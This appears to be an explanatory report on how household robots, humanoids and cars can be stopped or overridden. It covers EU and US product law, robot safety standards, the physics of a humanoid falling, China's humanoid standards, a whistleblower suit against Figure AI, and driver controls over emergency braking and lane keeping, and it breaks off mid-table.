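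Whether machinery law covers a battery-powered household appliance can depend on whether it has a radio. The Low Voltage Directive starts at 50 volts for alternating current and 75 volts for direct current, well above the voltage of a typical robot vacuum's battery. The Radio Equipment Directive has no minimum voltage and covers products that communicate by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The old Machinery Directive excluded household appliances only if the Low Voltage Directive covered them, so a vacuum with a low-voltage battery remained machinery even if it had Wi-Fi. This fits Roborock's declaration for the Saros Z70, which cites the Machinery Directive. From January 2027, a similar vacuum falls outside machinery law because it has Wi-Fi.

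A cheaper vacuum with the same motor and brushes but no radio would apparently remain in scope, even though the radio does not affect how hard the machine can bump into someone. Lawmakers drew this line to keep product laws from overlapping, and it does not match how dangerous the products are. This could matter more for the Saros Z70, whose arm is a hazard that an ordinary vacuum does not have.

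Products outside the Regulation still have to be safe. The Radio Equipment Directive applies the safety objectives of the Low Voltage Directive at any voltage, and these include protection from non-electrical dangers that experience has revealed. This works well for washing machines, which people have used for decades, but less well for a new type of robot. *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, identifies five major EU frameworks that affect makers of consumer robots. One of them, the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since December 2024.

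Robot mowers are an easier case because machinery law covers them. In that law, "household appliance" has usually meant equipment for housekeeping, such as cleaning and cooking, not garden machinery. EGMF's *Robotic Mowers*, a guide from the European garden machinery industry, lists the Machinery Directive and the Radio Equipment Directive among the laws that apply to these mowers. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* includes robotic lawnmowers under the new law too. A mower's radio does not remove it from machinery law, because the exclusion applies only to products that also belong to one of the listed groups.

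The European Commission also said in its 2024 guide to the old Directive that machinery law can cover products consumers use for fun. It included hoverboards unless toy law explicitly covers them, and said that drones can be included if they do not count as means of transport.

### The home humanoid

There are reasonable arguments both for and against applying the Machinery Regulation to a humanoid such as NEO. A maker could argue that the robot is a household appliance under the Radio Equipment Directive because it does housework, is sold for home use and has Wi-Fi. The international committee for household appliances is also drafting a standard for robots of this kind. On this reading, the Machinery Regulation would not apply, and none of the stopping rules described above would bind the maker.

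The opposing argument starts with the Regulation's purpose. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lawmakers intended the Regulation to cover autonomous mobile robots and AI better than the old Directive did. It would be odd if it did not cover the most capable robots that consumers can buy. A humanoid is also not much like an appliance such as a dishwasher, which has one function and stays in one place, because it may carry boxes in a warehouse as readily as plates in a kitchen. If the maker sells the same model to businesses, it is harder to argue that the product is intended for domestic use.

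The household-appliance committee's involvement doesn't show that a product isn't machinery, since the European mower standard also belongs to the household-appliance series and the industry treats mowers as machinery. The 2024 draft of ISO's standard for service robots has an annex on how it relates to the Machinery Regulation, so its drafters evidently expected at least some service robots to fall under that law. Compliance Gate lists service robots as covered but doesn't distinguish those for homes from those for hotels or hospitals.

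The argument for treating a humanoid as machinery seems stronger, but it is not conclusive. The maker first decides which law applies when it draws up its declaration of conformity, and a national authority or a court can later disagree. Until one of them does, or the Commission addresses the point in its guide, two companies could sell similar humanoids under different laws.

| Product | Does the Machinery Regulation apply from January 2027? | Main reason |
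|---|---|---|
| Television or smart speaker | No | Audio, video or information technology equipment |
| Robot vacuum with Wi-Fi | Probably not | Household appliance with a radio |
| Robot vacuum with a low-voltage battery and no radio | Apparently yes | Neither the radio nor the low-voltage law covers it |
| Robot mower | Almost certainly | Garden machinery, not a household appliance |
| Motorised adjustable bed | Yes | The exclusion leaves out electrically operated furniture |
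| Home humanoid | Unsettled | May or may not be a household appliance |

### Standards for mowers, vacuums and household robots

Makers of household appliances mostly use the IEC 60335 series. Part 1 contains general requirements, and each Part 2 adds requirements for one type of appliance. Part 2-2 covers both robot vacuums and ordinary vacuum cleaners, and Part 2-107 covers robotic mowers.

The robotic mower is the clearest example of a household robot with a dedicated stop. EGMF's guide covers mowers that conform to EN 60335-1 and EN 50636-2-107, the European standard for robotic mowers. Its introductory picture labels only the mower, the charging station and a "Manual Stop". A prominent stop makes sense because a mower carries moving blades around a garden where children and pets may be playing, whereas a robot vacuum has only a brush. The guide advises inspectors to test a mower only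 against the standards in its maker's declaration, so the year of the standard cited there can affect what an inspector checks.

A humanoid fits neither of these standards, and the International Electrotechnical Commission is writing a new one. BSI, the British standards body, published an early proposal in *Household and similar electrical appliances*, which explains that appliances people used to operate by hand are gaining various degrees of autonomy. The proposed standard would cover mains- and battery-powered robots for indoor household use, but not robot vacuums, robotic mowers or personal care robots, which have their own standards.

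The resulting draft appears to be IEC 63682. *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), from the German electrical standards publisher VDE, lists it as a committee draft for vote, meaning that national committees can comment and vote on the text. The German edition came out in May 2026 and was open to objections until 15 July. The draft still covers only indoor appliances, up to 250 volts for single-phase products and 480 volts for others.

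ISO is revising its 2014 standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482. The new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft registered for formal approval, the last major step before publication. It will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots.

The same robot could fall under both projects. A humanoid that clears the table looks like a household robot under the IEC draft, but if it also helps an elderly person out of a chair, it looks like a personal care robot under ISO 13482. The IEC proposal states that it does not overlap with ISO's work, but that division depends on each robot having a recognisable purpose. A software update that enabled a robot to lift people could move it from one standard towards the other with no change to its hardware.

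ISO's 2024 draft revision, which it circulated for a vote that ended that November, has clauses on stopping functions, braking, interlocks that prevent an unintended start or restart, power failure, wireless command devices, autonomous decisions, and moving a robot in an emergency. The last of these matters because a robot that has stopped on top of someone is still dangerous, and a person nearby needs a way to move it.

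### Does the ISO revision go far enough?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision misses the hardest problem. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety in a home depends on how a robot and a person affect each other. The robot's movement changes what the person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. Lee accepts that the standard identifies such hazards but says it lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for them.

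If a robot stops exactly as designed but an older person steps back from it in alarm and trips, the robot would still pass a test that covers only the machine.

Lee also rejects limiting where and how a robot may work as a remedy, because a humanoid that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults is not much use in a home, where children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal. This position is hard to reconcile with the Machinery Regulation, which requires a defined task and movement space for machines that learn. Lee would also like older adults to have a larger role in writing the standard, since many care robots are meant for them and they move differently from the healthy adults engineers tend to assume as users.

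The criticism is persuasive about interaction, but the revision does contain some tests and limits. In the 2024 draft, most hazards have their own clause on verification and validation. An annex that makers must follow sets performance requirements for safety functions, and another annex gives an example method for evaluating braking distance. Enforcement comes from authorities applying the law, not from standards bodies. Lee's stronger complaint is that nobody has yet turned "safe around this particular person" into something a laboratory can measure, a problem that a better stop button would not solve.

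### The "stop button" in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement applies to few household products.

The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build the stop. Organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, must assign competent people to oversee it. Someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so the owner of a home robot has no duty to appoint a supervisor. The Article is written for professional overseers rather than parents at home.

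The larger obstacle is the definition of "high-risk". An AI system in a product generally qualifies if one of the EU laws listed in the Act covers it as a safety component or as the product itself, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. A television's voice assistant clearly does not meet these conditions. The AI in a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi usually would not either, because the maker can normally assess the vacuum's physical safety without an outside body.

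The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. If a humanoid robot counted as machinery, kept learning how to recognise people, and relied on that recognition to trigger a protective stop, its recognition system would probably be high-risk.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition and the timetable. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The recitals exclude systems intended solely for convenience, automation or user assistance, yet the definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property. A model that plans a robot's chores is for convenience, but if it fails while the robot is holding a kitchen knife, someone could be hurt.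 The text could be read to include or exclude such a model, and makers have a reason to prefer the narrower reading.

The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, and the rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately to 2 December 2027. A model lawfully on the market before its deadline can stay on sale unless the maker significantly changes its design.

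The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's list where most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, makers may follow standards written for the AI Act to show that their high-risk AI meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements.

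Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves safeguards unsettled for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, does not apply the emergency brake, and leaves no record to explain the failure. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee, and worry that an even narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking.

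EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, presents the change as less worrying. It describes the duties as reorganised rather than removed, but acknowledges that much depends on what the Commission writes. The existing safety requirements for machinery also remain in force.

The delay probably matters less for the stop itself than Ståhl and Romani's article might suggest, because the Machinery Regulation's own rules on emergency stops and on machines that learn apply from January 2027, well before Article 14 would have applied to any product. The greater risk is that the Commission misses its deadline or weakens the requirements for human oversight, which demand more than a stop button. If humanoids turn out to count as household appliances, the dispute won't affect them, because they will be outside the Machinery Regulation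 and their AI may not count as high-risk.

### The United States

American law works differently. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the main federal agency for consumer products, does not approve most products before sale. It can set mandatory safety standards, ban dangerous products and seek recalls. Companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. But the Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of imposing its own if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and makers are likely to follow it.

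No federal rule specifically requires a home robot with AI to have an emergency stop. In March, Ingold (2026) reported in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that the Commission had not completed any mandatory standard for consumer robots with AI. The Commission has held forums on the subject and acknowledges that products that learn after purchase are hard to test beforehand. Voluntary standards also leave gaps. Ingold notes that ISO 25785-1, the first international safety standard for two-legged robots, covers only industrial workplaces.

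The Commission could act against a robot without a usable stop if it found the product defective and hazardous. But recalls usually follow injuries or reports of danger, whereas the European rules require a maker to consider, before the first sale, how the robot will be stopped. An American company has other reasons to fit a good stop, including the risk of lawsuits and wanting to sell in Europe, but neither gives a buyer a specification to check.

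Ingold proposes sorting robots into tiers by what they can physically do and how independently they act, with stricter requirements at each higher tier. Smart speakers would be in the lowest tier, followed by vacuum and delivery robots, then home robots with arms, and finally humanoids that care for children, patients or elderly people. This is a better test for deciding which products need an emergency stop than the EU's, under which a Wi-Fi chip can change whether a product needs one. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a vacuum with a small arm, and Ingold considers new federal rules politically unlikely in the near term. Unitree's R1 humanoid is already on sale for $4,900, and American buyers have to find out from the manual how to stop it.

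## How can a robot be stopped if it falls over without power?

Most machines stop when someone cuts their power, but a two-legged robot falls over. Its feet are small, most of its weight is well above them, and it stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its lean. ISO's draft standard 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, calls this "actively controlled stability". The term also covers four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Cutting such a robot's power can injure someone standing next to it, but the gentler ways of stopping it rely on equipment that may have caused the emergency.

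### How fast a robot falls

The simplest model of a standing robot is an inverted pendulum. All the mass is at one point, on top of a stiff, weightless rod that pivots at the ankle. If the mass is slightly off centre, gravity pulls it further over, and the pull grows with the lean. For small angles, the lean after a time t is

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t / τ), with τ = √(h / g)

where θ₀ is the lean at the start, h is the height of the mass and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The function cosh rises slowly at first and then exponentially. With the mass at 0.9 metres, the time constant τ is √(0.9 / 9.81), or about 0.3 seconds. Once the fall is under way, the lean doubles roughly every 0.2 seconds.

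If the power goes off while the robot is leaning by one degree, which a person would hardly notice, the lean reaches 45 degrees when cosh(t / τ) equals 45, after 4.5 time constants or about 1.4 seconds. The small-angle formula isn't exact at 45 degrees, but the full equation gives almost the same time. The robot hits the floor about 0.2 seconds after reaching 45 degrees. Starting from a tenth of a degree adds only 0.7 seconds to the fall. Real robots have their mass spread between feet and head, which slows the fall slightly. If the mass is spread evenly, the first 45 degrees take about 1.6 seconds.

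The motors can prevent the fall only early in that time. A standing robot resists a forward lean by pressing down with its toes, so the length of its foot limits how far it can lean and still recover. If the foot extends 10 centimetres in front of the ankle, the motors have to start working again within about 0.6 seconds. After that, the robot will fall unless it takes a step.

China's new national standard for humanoid motion control requires a robot to update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. At the slowest permitted rate, a robot would recalculate its movement about 30 times in those 0.6 seconds. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing research centre that led the drafting, told Beijing Daily (*从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026) that a humanoid updating fewer than 200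 times a second can barely move.

The energy of the fall is the robot's mass times gravitational acceleration times the drop in height of its centre of mass. The table compares a 30-kilogram robot, the weight of 1X's NEO, with a 68-kilogram one, assuming that both have a centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground when standing.

| Robot | Full fall from standing | Released by the time it leans 45° | Full fall from a crouch, mass at 0.4 m |
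|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kg | 265 joules | 78 joules | 118 joules |
| 68 kg | 600 joules | 176 joules | 267 joules |

A 10-kilogram weight would have to drop 2.7 metres to reach 265 joules, and 6.1 metres to reach 600. The floor and the robot's frame absorb some of this energy, so the person underneath doesn't take all of it. The robot hits an adult standing close by early in its fall, when it has released less than a third of its energy, but it hits a toddler sitting on the floor near the end, when it has released most of it.

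Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, advises people to stay at least 3 metres from any full-size walking robot (Edwards, 2025, *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*). A falling robot reaches about as far as it is tall, so 3 metres leaves some room for it to stumble first. Few people could keep that distance from a robot in their kitchen.

### Cutting power, damping, crouching and standing still

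Cutting the power to the motors needs only a switch, and it works even when the software malfunctions. The robot then falls with the energies listed in the table, and it may not stay where it lands. Rainbow Robotics warns users of the RBQ, its four-legged robot, that the legs do not lock when the power is off. On a slope, stairs or a slippery floor, the robot can still slide, roll or fall. In the manual, the company tells users to check the floor and the robot's posture first, and to approach only from a safe direction.

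Damping is gentler. A damped joint, like a door closer, resists movement more strongly the faster it moves, but it doesn't hold a position. The red button on the RBQ puts every joint into "High Damping", so the legs stop responding to commands and the robot settles to the floor. The emergency button in the RBQ's app cuts power to all the motors, so the robot falls harder if a user reaches for the tablet because it is closer.

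Damping works better on four-legged robots than on two-legged ones. A four-legged robot's weight lies between its feet, so it tends to sink straight down. Damping slows a two-legged robot's fall but can't prevent it, because a damper resists only while the joint is moving. In the example above, damping at the ankles stops helping once the robot leans past about six degrees and tips over the front edge of its foot. Damping at the knees and hips probably helps more, because those joints bend as the robot falls and turn part of its energy into heat.

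In a controlled crouch, the robot lowers itself while it still has power and switches its motors off once it is down. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, crouches when it detects a possible safety problem and lies in a fetal position when it powers off, according to the news site The Information, quoted in FutureParty's *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches*. Lowering the mass to 0.4 metres removes more than half of the energy, but a robot that lost power while squatting on its feet would topple faster than a standing one, because the time constant shrinks with height to 0.2 seconds. The fetal position therefore matters as much as the crouch, because the robot has to end up resting on something wider than its feet.

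A crouch also takes perhaps a second and needs clear space, but there may be a table in front of the robot or a dog under it. Humanoids are poorly equipped to detect a dog underneath them. Robotics & Automation News cites Peng Zhihui, co-founder of the Chinese robot maker Agibot, on the importance of touch for industrial tasks, and identifies the lack of standardised touch sensors as a bottleneck. It adds that a robot without reliable touch might not detect that it is crushing a hand. Such a robot could also lower itself onto a child's foot without detecting it.

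The remaining option is for the robot to stand still with its motors on, which the electrical standard for machinery permits if cutting the power would create additional risks. This keeps the robot from falling and crushing someone. It is clearly the best response to a brief alarm, such as a child running past. But the motors can still move the robot, and it will fall anyway when the battery runs out unless it sits down first.

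None of these stops is instant when the robot is walking. For safety-related stops, Rainbow Robotics tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors.

### When the balance controller is at fault

The advantage of the gentler stops over cutting the power depends on what caused the emergency. If a person has stepped too close, the robot's computer is still working and can carry out any of these stops. If the balance controller has crashed, or is acting on a false reading from its tilt sensor, the table below applies.

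| Way of stopping | What must still work | If the balance controller is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | A switch and its circuit | It still works, and the robot falls |
| Damp the joints | The electronics at each motor, or a circuit that shorts the motor's windings | It can still work, and the robot sinks or topples slowly |
| Crouch, then cut the power | Balance controller, sensors, motors, battery and a clear floor | The robot may fall during the crouch, or never start it |
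| Stand still under power | Balance controller, sensors, motors and battery | The robot may fall, or keep moving with full strength |

Damping is the most useful fallback because it can work without the balance controller. The electronics beside each motor can provide it without further instructions. An engineer can also add a circuit that connects a motor's windings to each other, which makes the motor resist turning even without power.

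A sensible design would try the stops in order. When someone presses the button, the robot starts to crouch while a separate safety controller monitors the movement with its own tilt sensor. If the robot leans more than a few degrees or isn't down within a set time, the safety controller damps the joints and then cuts the power. Factory motors use a timer in the same way to back up a controlled stop. The second tilt sensor is essential because a fault in a shared sensor would affect both the safety controller and the controller it supervises.

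The set time must be long enough for a working robot to finish crouching before the power goes off, but if it is too long, a malfunctioning robot keeps its full strength for another second or two, which is enough for several blows. Makers could reduce the problem by treating the arms and legs separately. The arms are usually what hits people, and the robot doesn't need them to stand, so the button could cut their power or damp them at once while the legs lower the robot into a crouch. However, an arm might then drop what it was holding.

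### ISO 25785-1 and the argument about strictness

In June 2026 the ISO standard was still a committee draft, which committee members review before a wider vote. Novanta, a component maker with a seat in the working group, says in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. If the group keeps to that schedule, ISO will publish the standard around the middle of 2028.

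Even then the standard will not apply in homes, because it covers only industrial workplaces. For household robots, it refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person, including remotely. A planned second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a companion US technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, on the same kind of industrial robot.

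Robot makers play a large part in the drafting, so companies that sell robots help decide how safe the robots must be. Tech Briefs (2025) lists the leaders of the American delegation as Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, the industry's trade group. This is normal for technical standards, and few people outside these companies know how a humanoid behaves when it fails.

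*Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids*, Rocket Drew's report for The Information, describes a rift among roboticists over how strict the standards should be. According to FutureParty, most of the discussion happens in the trade group's quarterly meetings, where some participants put safety above everything else and others worry that heavy rules could stifle innovation. People in the industry also disagree about whether an accessible stop button is the safest option.

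That last doubt has some merit. A rule that every humanoid must have a red button that cuts its power would be strict and easy to check, but the button might be worse than none for someone standing beside a 68-kilogram robot that could fall on them. This is a better argument for improving the stop than for leaving it out. At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise of Agility complained that the humanoid industry was silent on safety and lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability". Wise also said that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without both of them handling the same object.

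A standard could avoid the choice between strict and flexible rules by limiting the result, such as how hard a falling robot may hit something, and leaving the method to the maker. This would first require a way to measure the result. A study group of the engineering association IEEE, with more than 60 members, recommended measures of stability and tests of how robots respond to a fall, as Oitzman (2025) reported in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM, who led the group, proposes that ASTM, IEEE and the American measurement institute NIST define how to measure stability, while ISO and ANSI set rules for what a robot does when it becomes unstable. Prather calls stability the number one safety concern with humanoids.

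In September 2025, Prather expected the standards to be finished in 18 to 36 months, or between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concluded that companies could not safely deploy humanoids around people before then, and hoped the wait would reduce the pressure to rush. That doesn't seem to have happened. A year later, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) described Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X as collecting large pre-orders for robots that work beside people, while the safety standards were still far from ready.

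Academic research doesn't fill the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies published since 2021. Most concern physical safety, and recent ones include control methods for handling broken hardware and falls. Far fewer deal with standards, which Sárosi says lag behind the technology.

### China's standards

China is moving faster, and its rules also cover robots outside industry. In February 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework for humanoid standards, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. Robotics & Automation News reports that the framework calls for emergency stops, limits on force and a "minimum risk condition". A robot that loses the connection to its control system, or meets a situation it doesn't recognise, must go into a safe state, for example by freezing in place or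 slowly lowering its arms.

Freezing in place is good advice if the robot loses its connection to a server, because the computer in its body still works and can keep it standing. If the robot loses its balance controller, it cannot freeze, and the framework's examples don't cover that case.

The first six national standards followed in October and take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general principles, perception, decision-making, movement, manipulation and a platform for simulated tests. The movement standard recommends that a robot near people move no faster than 0.5 metres per second, about half of normal walking speed. This standard is voluntary, as the financial site JRJ noted in *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026).

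The speed limit would help with collisions. The home robot that needed 1.04 metres to stop from 0.8 metres per second would need 0.61 metres from 0.5 metres per second. The limit would do almost nothing about falls, because a 68-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 metres per second has about 8.5 joules of energy from its motion, compared with 600 from its height.

Binding rules may come next. On 2 December 2026, the ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids and invited public comment from 3 to 9 December. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), covers the plan to write these standards, so makers don't yet have requirements to follow. One standard would cover electrical safety and another mechanical safety. A rule on stopping and falling would probably fit best in the mechanical safety standard.

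A third standard would cover ethical design. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that a humanoid would need a single control to turn off its "emotional mode". It would also have to keep reminding people that it is a robot and ask for the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. These rules would disable or hold back a function while the robot keeps working, so they are closer to a microphone button than to an emergency stop.

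In August the ministry published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). By August, Chinese makers had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half of the world's total by the ministry's count, so its mandatory rules could affect robots sold in other countries even if those countries never adopt the rules.

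### The lawsuit against Figure AI

No standard requires companies to address this question, and a dispute over how one company handled safety has gone to court. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

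Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* details the complaint. Gruendel claims to have arrived to find no formal safety procedures or risk assessments for the robots. In impact tests in July 2025, a robot allegedly struck with twenty times the force that causes pain, which Gruendel calculated to be more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. Gruendel then pressed for an emergency stop to protect staff working near the robots. Figure allegedly cooperated at first but later largely abandoned the effort.

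A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the claims are "falsehoods" it will discredit in court. Both reports date from the time of the filing and include no finding by a judge or jury, so none of the allegations should count as established.

If the account of the refrigerator is accurate, it shows why a maker can't rely on a slow crouch alone. A robot swinging its arms with that much force needs to lose power immediately, even if that makes it fall. The complaint is also relevant to homes, because it alleges that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, asked Gruendel in early 2025 what it would take to put the robots in them.

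### Stopping a humanoid at home

Public discussion of 1X's staff remotely operating its $20,000 NEO robot has mostly been about privacy. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) argues that 1X should make remote operation its business, with remote workers cleaning homes through the robot. Crowe wants 1X to tell customers when someone is controlling the robot and to build in strong privacy safeguards. The article doesn't discuss how a person in the room would stop the robot while the operator is moving it.

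An operator can't balance a robot over the internet, because a lean can double during a delay of 0.2 seconds. The balance controller therefore has to be in the robot, where it keeps working if the connection drops or the operator walks away. A lost connection is one of the easier emergencies for a humanoid to handle, because the robot can crouch by itself.

Operator mistakes are harder to handle. The operator sees the room through the robot's cameras and may not notice a child behind it, while a parent standing there does. The parent needs a button on the robot that, like those in factories, overrides all other commands and resets only by hand. The parent should be able to stop the robot without coming within reach of its arms, which is a reason to add a portable stop, or at least to put the button on the robot's back. Rainbow Robotics puts the RBQ's button at the rear.

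Getting the robot up again needs as much care as stopping it. Rainbow Robotics tells RBQ users to release the button, restore the robot's standing posture, and then find and fix the cause before using it again. The factory order, finding the cause before releasing the button, is better in a home because a robot with a faulty balance controller might fall again while standing up.

A maker's video can't show whether any of this works. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, whom Koetsier cites, notes that homes contain children, pets, clutter and changing light, and Koetsier adds that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles rare and messy situations. A robot that crouches safely on an empty laboratory floor may still fall when it crouches at the top of the stairs. Buyers would learn more from a manual that states what each stop does to the legs, how long it takes, whether it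 works during remote operation, and what the robot does if its balance controller fails.

Some households could avoid most of the problem by choosing a robot without legs. The Chinese company Dobot, for instance, has released both a two-legged humanoid, Atom, and a wheeled one, Atom W. ISO's draft also counts robots that balance on wheels as unstable, so the base has to be wide and heavy enough to keep the robot standing with the power off. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but its owner can cut its power without having to get out of the way.

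## What can a driver override or switch off in a car?

Cutting a car's power at motorway speed would leave the driver coasting in fast traffic, possibly with heavier steering and weaker brakes. The safe way to stop is to slow down under control and pull off the road, so drivers seldom need a switch that shuts down the whole car. They more often need to take control back from automatic functions that brake, steer or monitor the speed limit.

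A driver can briefly override an automated function by braking or by steering against it, and the function stays on. A button or menu may also let the driver disable the function for one trip, until the car next starts. Disabling it permanently would keep it off until someone turned it back on. European law guarantees that drivers can override the main safety systems and allows them to disable those systems for one trip, but not permanently. A US standard that doesn't yet apply will largely remove the option to disable emergency braking, even for one trip.

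### What drivers can switch off in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, emergency lane keeping and advanced emergency braking. Intelligent speed assistance alerts a driver who exceeds the speed limit. Emergency lane keeping steers the car, or brakes individual wheels, when it drifts out of its lane. Advanced emergency braking applies the brakes when the car is about to hit a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, said in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* that every new car sold in the EU would need these systems by 2024.

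Speed assistance is the easiest system to switch off, because the law requires makers to provide a way. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), the driver can disable the whole system or only the warnings. A maker may also offer a mute button that ends a single warning. A light stays on while the whole system is off, and turning the system back on must take no more actions than turning it off. Even when the system is on, it must always let the driver exceed the speed it prompts, including in versions that hold the car at the limit.

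The rules for lane keeping and emergency braking are stricter. Drivers must be able to override both, but can switch them off only one at a time and only through a sequence of actions. For lane keeping, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) requires at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing and holding a button, or selecting a menu option and confirming it. These conditions apply "when a vehicle is equipped with a means" to switch lane keeping off, so a maker can apparently leave out the off switch. Drivers must be able to silence the warning sound easily while keeping the steering correction on.

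The lane-keeping rules also limit the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a 5-kilogram bag. Once the driver has overridden it, the car must not suddenly withdraw much of its steering support, because a driver pushing against a force that vanishes could swerve. If the system works by braking individual wheels, the driver must be able to override it by turning the steering wheel no more than 25 degrees.

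All three systems come back on when the driver next switches on the car. The speed assistance rules let the maker keep that system off until someone opens the driver's door, so it might stay off if the driver turns the car off at a level crossing and stays in the seat. A person who dislikes the system and makes two trips a day has to switch it off about 730 times a year. Someone who borrows the car gets the protection without having to check a menu.

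Drivers can also lose one safety system by switching off another. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and a driver stuck in snow may turn it off so that the wheels can spin. On some cars this also turns off emergency braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes a proposal to require at least two deliberate actions in that case. It would amend UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152*, the international rules on emergency braking for cars and vans, which came into force in 2020. Without the change, a single press could leave the car unable to brake automatically for pedestrians for the rest of the trip.

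A driver can't switch off the event data recorder, which stores the car's speed, braking, position and the state of its safety systems shortly before, during and after a collision. The law forbids it from recording anything that identifies the individual car or its owner, and national authorities may use the data only to research and analyse accidents. The recorder never affects how the car drives, so a driver has no safety reason to turn it off, though some may still object to having it.

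### The American standard for emergency braking

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued a stricter rule in May 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) established Standard 127, usually called FMVSS 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically in an emergency, including for pedestrians. The system must work at up to 145 kilometres per hour when the car is about to hit another vehicle, and up to 73 when it is about to hit a pedestrian.

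A maker must not provide a control that puts the system into a mode where it no longer meets these requirements, according to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the current text in the US government's online code. The driver could still have some settings, such as an earlier or later warning, as long as the car passes the tests in every one of them. The standard has a few exceptions:

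- Makers may give police forces a secure off control, but only in vehicles that a law enforcement agency owns.
- The system may switch off in low-range four-wheel drive, which drivers use for slow off-road driving, or when the driver selects a tow mode.
- It may also switch off when another system in the vehicle would interfere with it.

Automatic braking must return to its original setting each time the driver starts the car, unless the driver left the car in low-range four-wheel drive. Tow mode could become a loophole, since this wording doesn't require a trailer. A driver who doesn't want automatic braking could select tow mode after each start, though this might also change how the car accelerates and shifts gear.

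The standard has no requirement on overriding, so makers decide whether a driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator or steering away. The EU makes override a condition of approval. An American driver could therefore have no off switch and no guaranteed way to override the braking.

| Function | Can the driver override it? | Can the driver switch it off for one trip? | Can the driver switch it off permanently? |
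|---|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance (EU) | Yes | Yes, and makers must provide a way | No |
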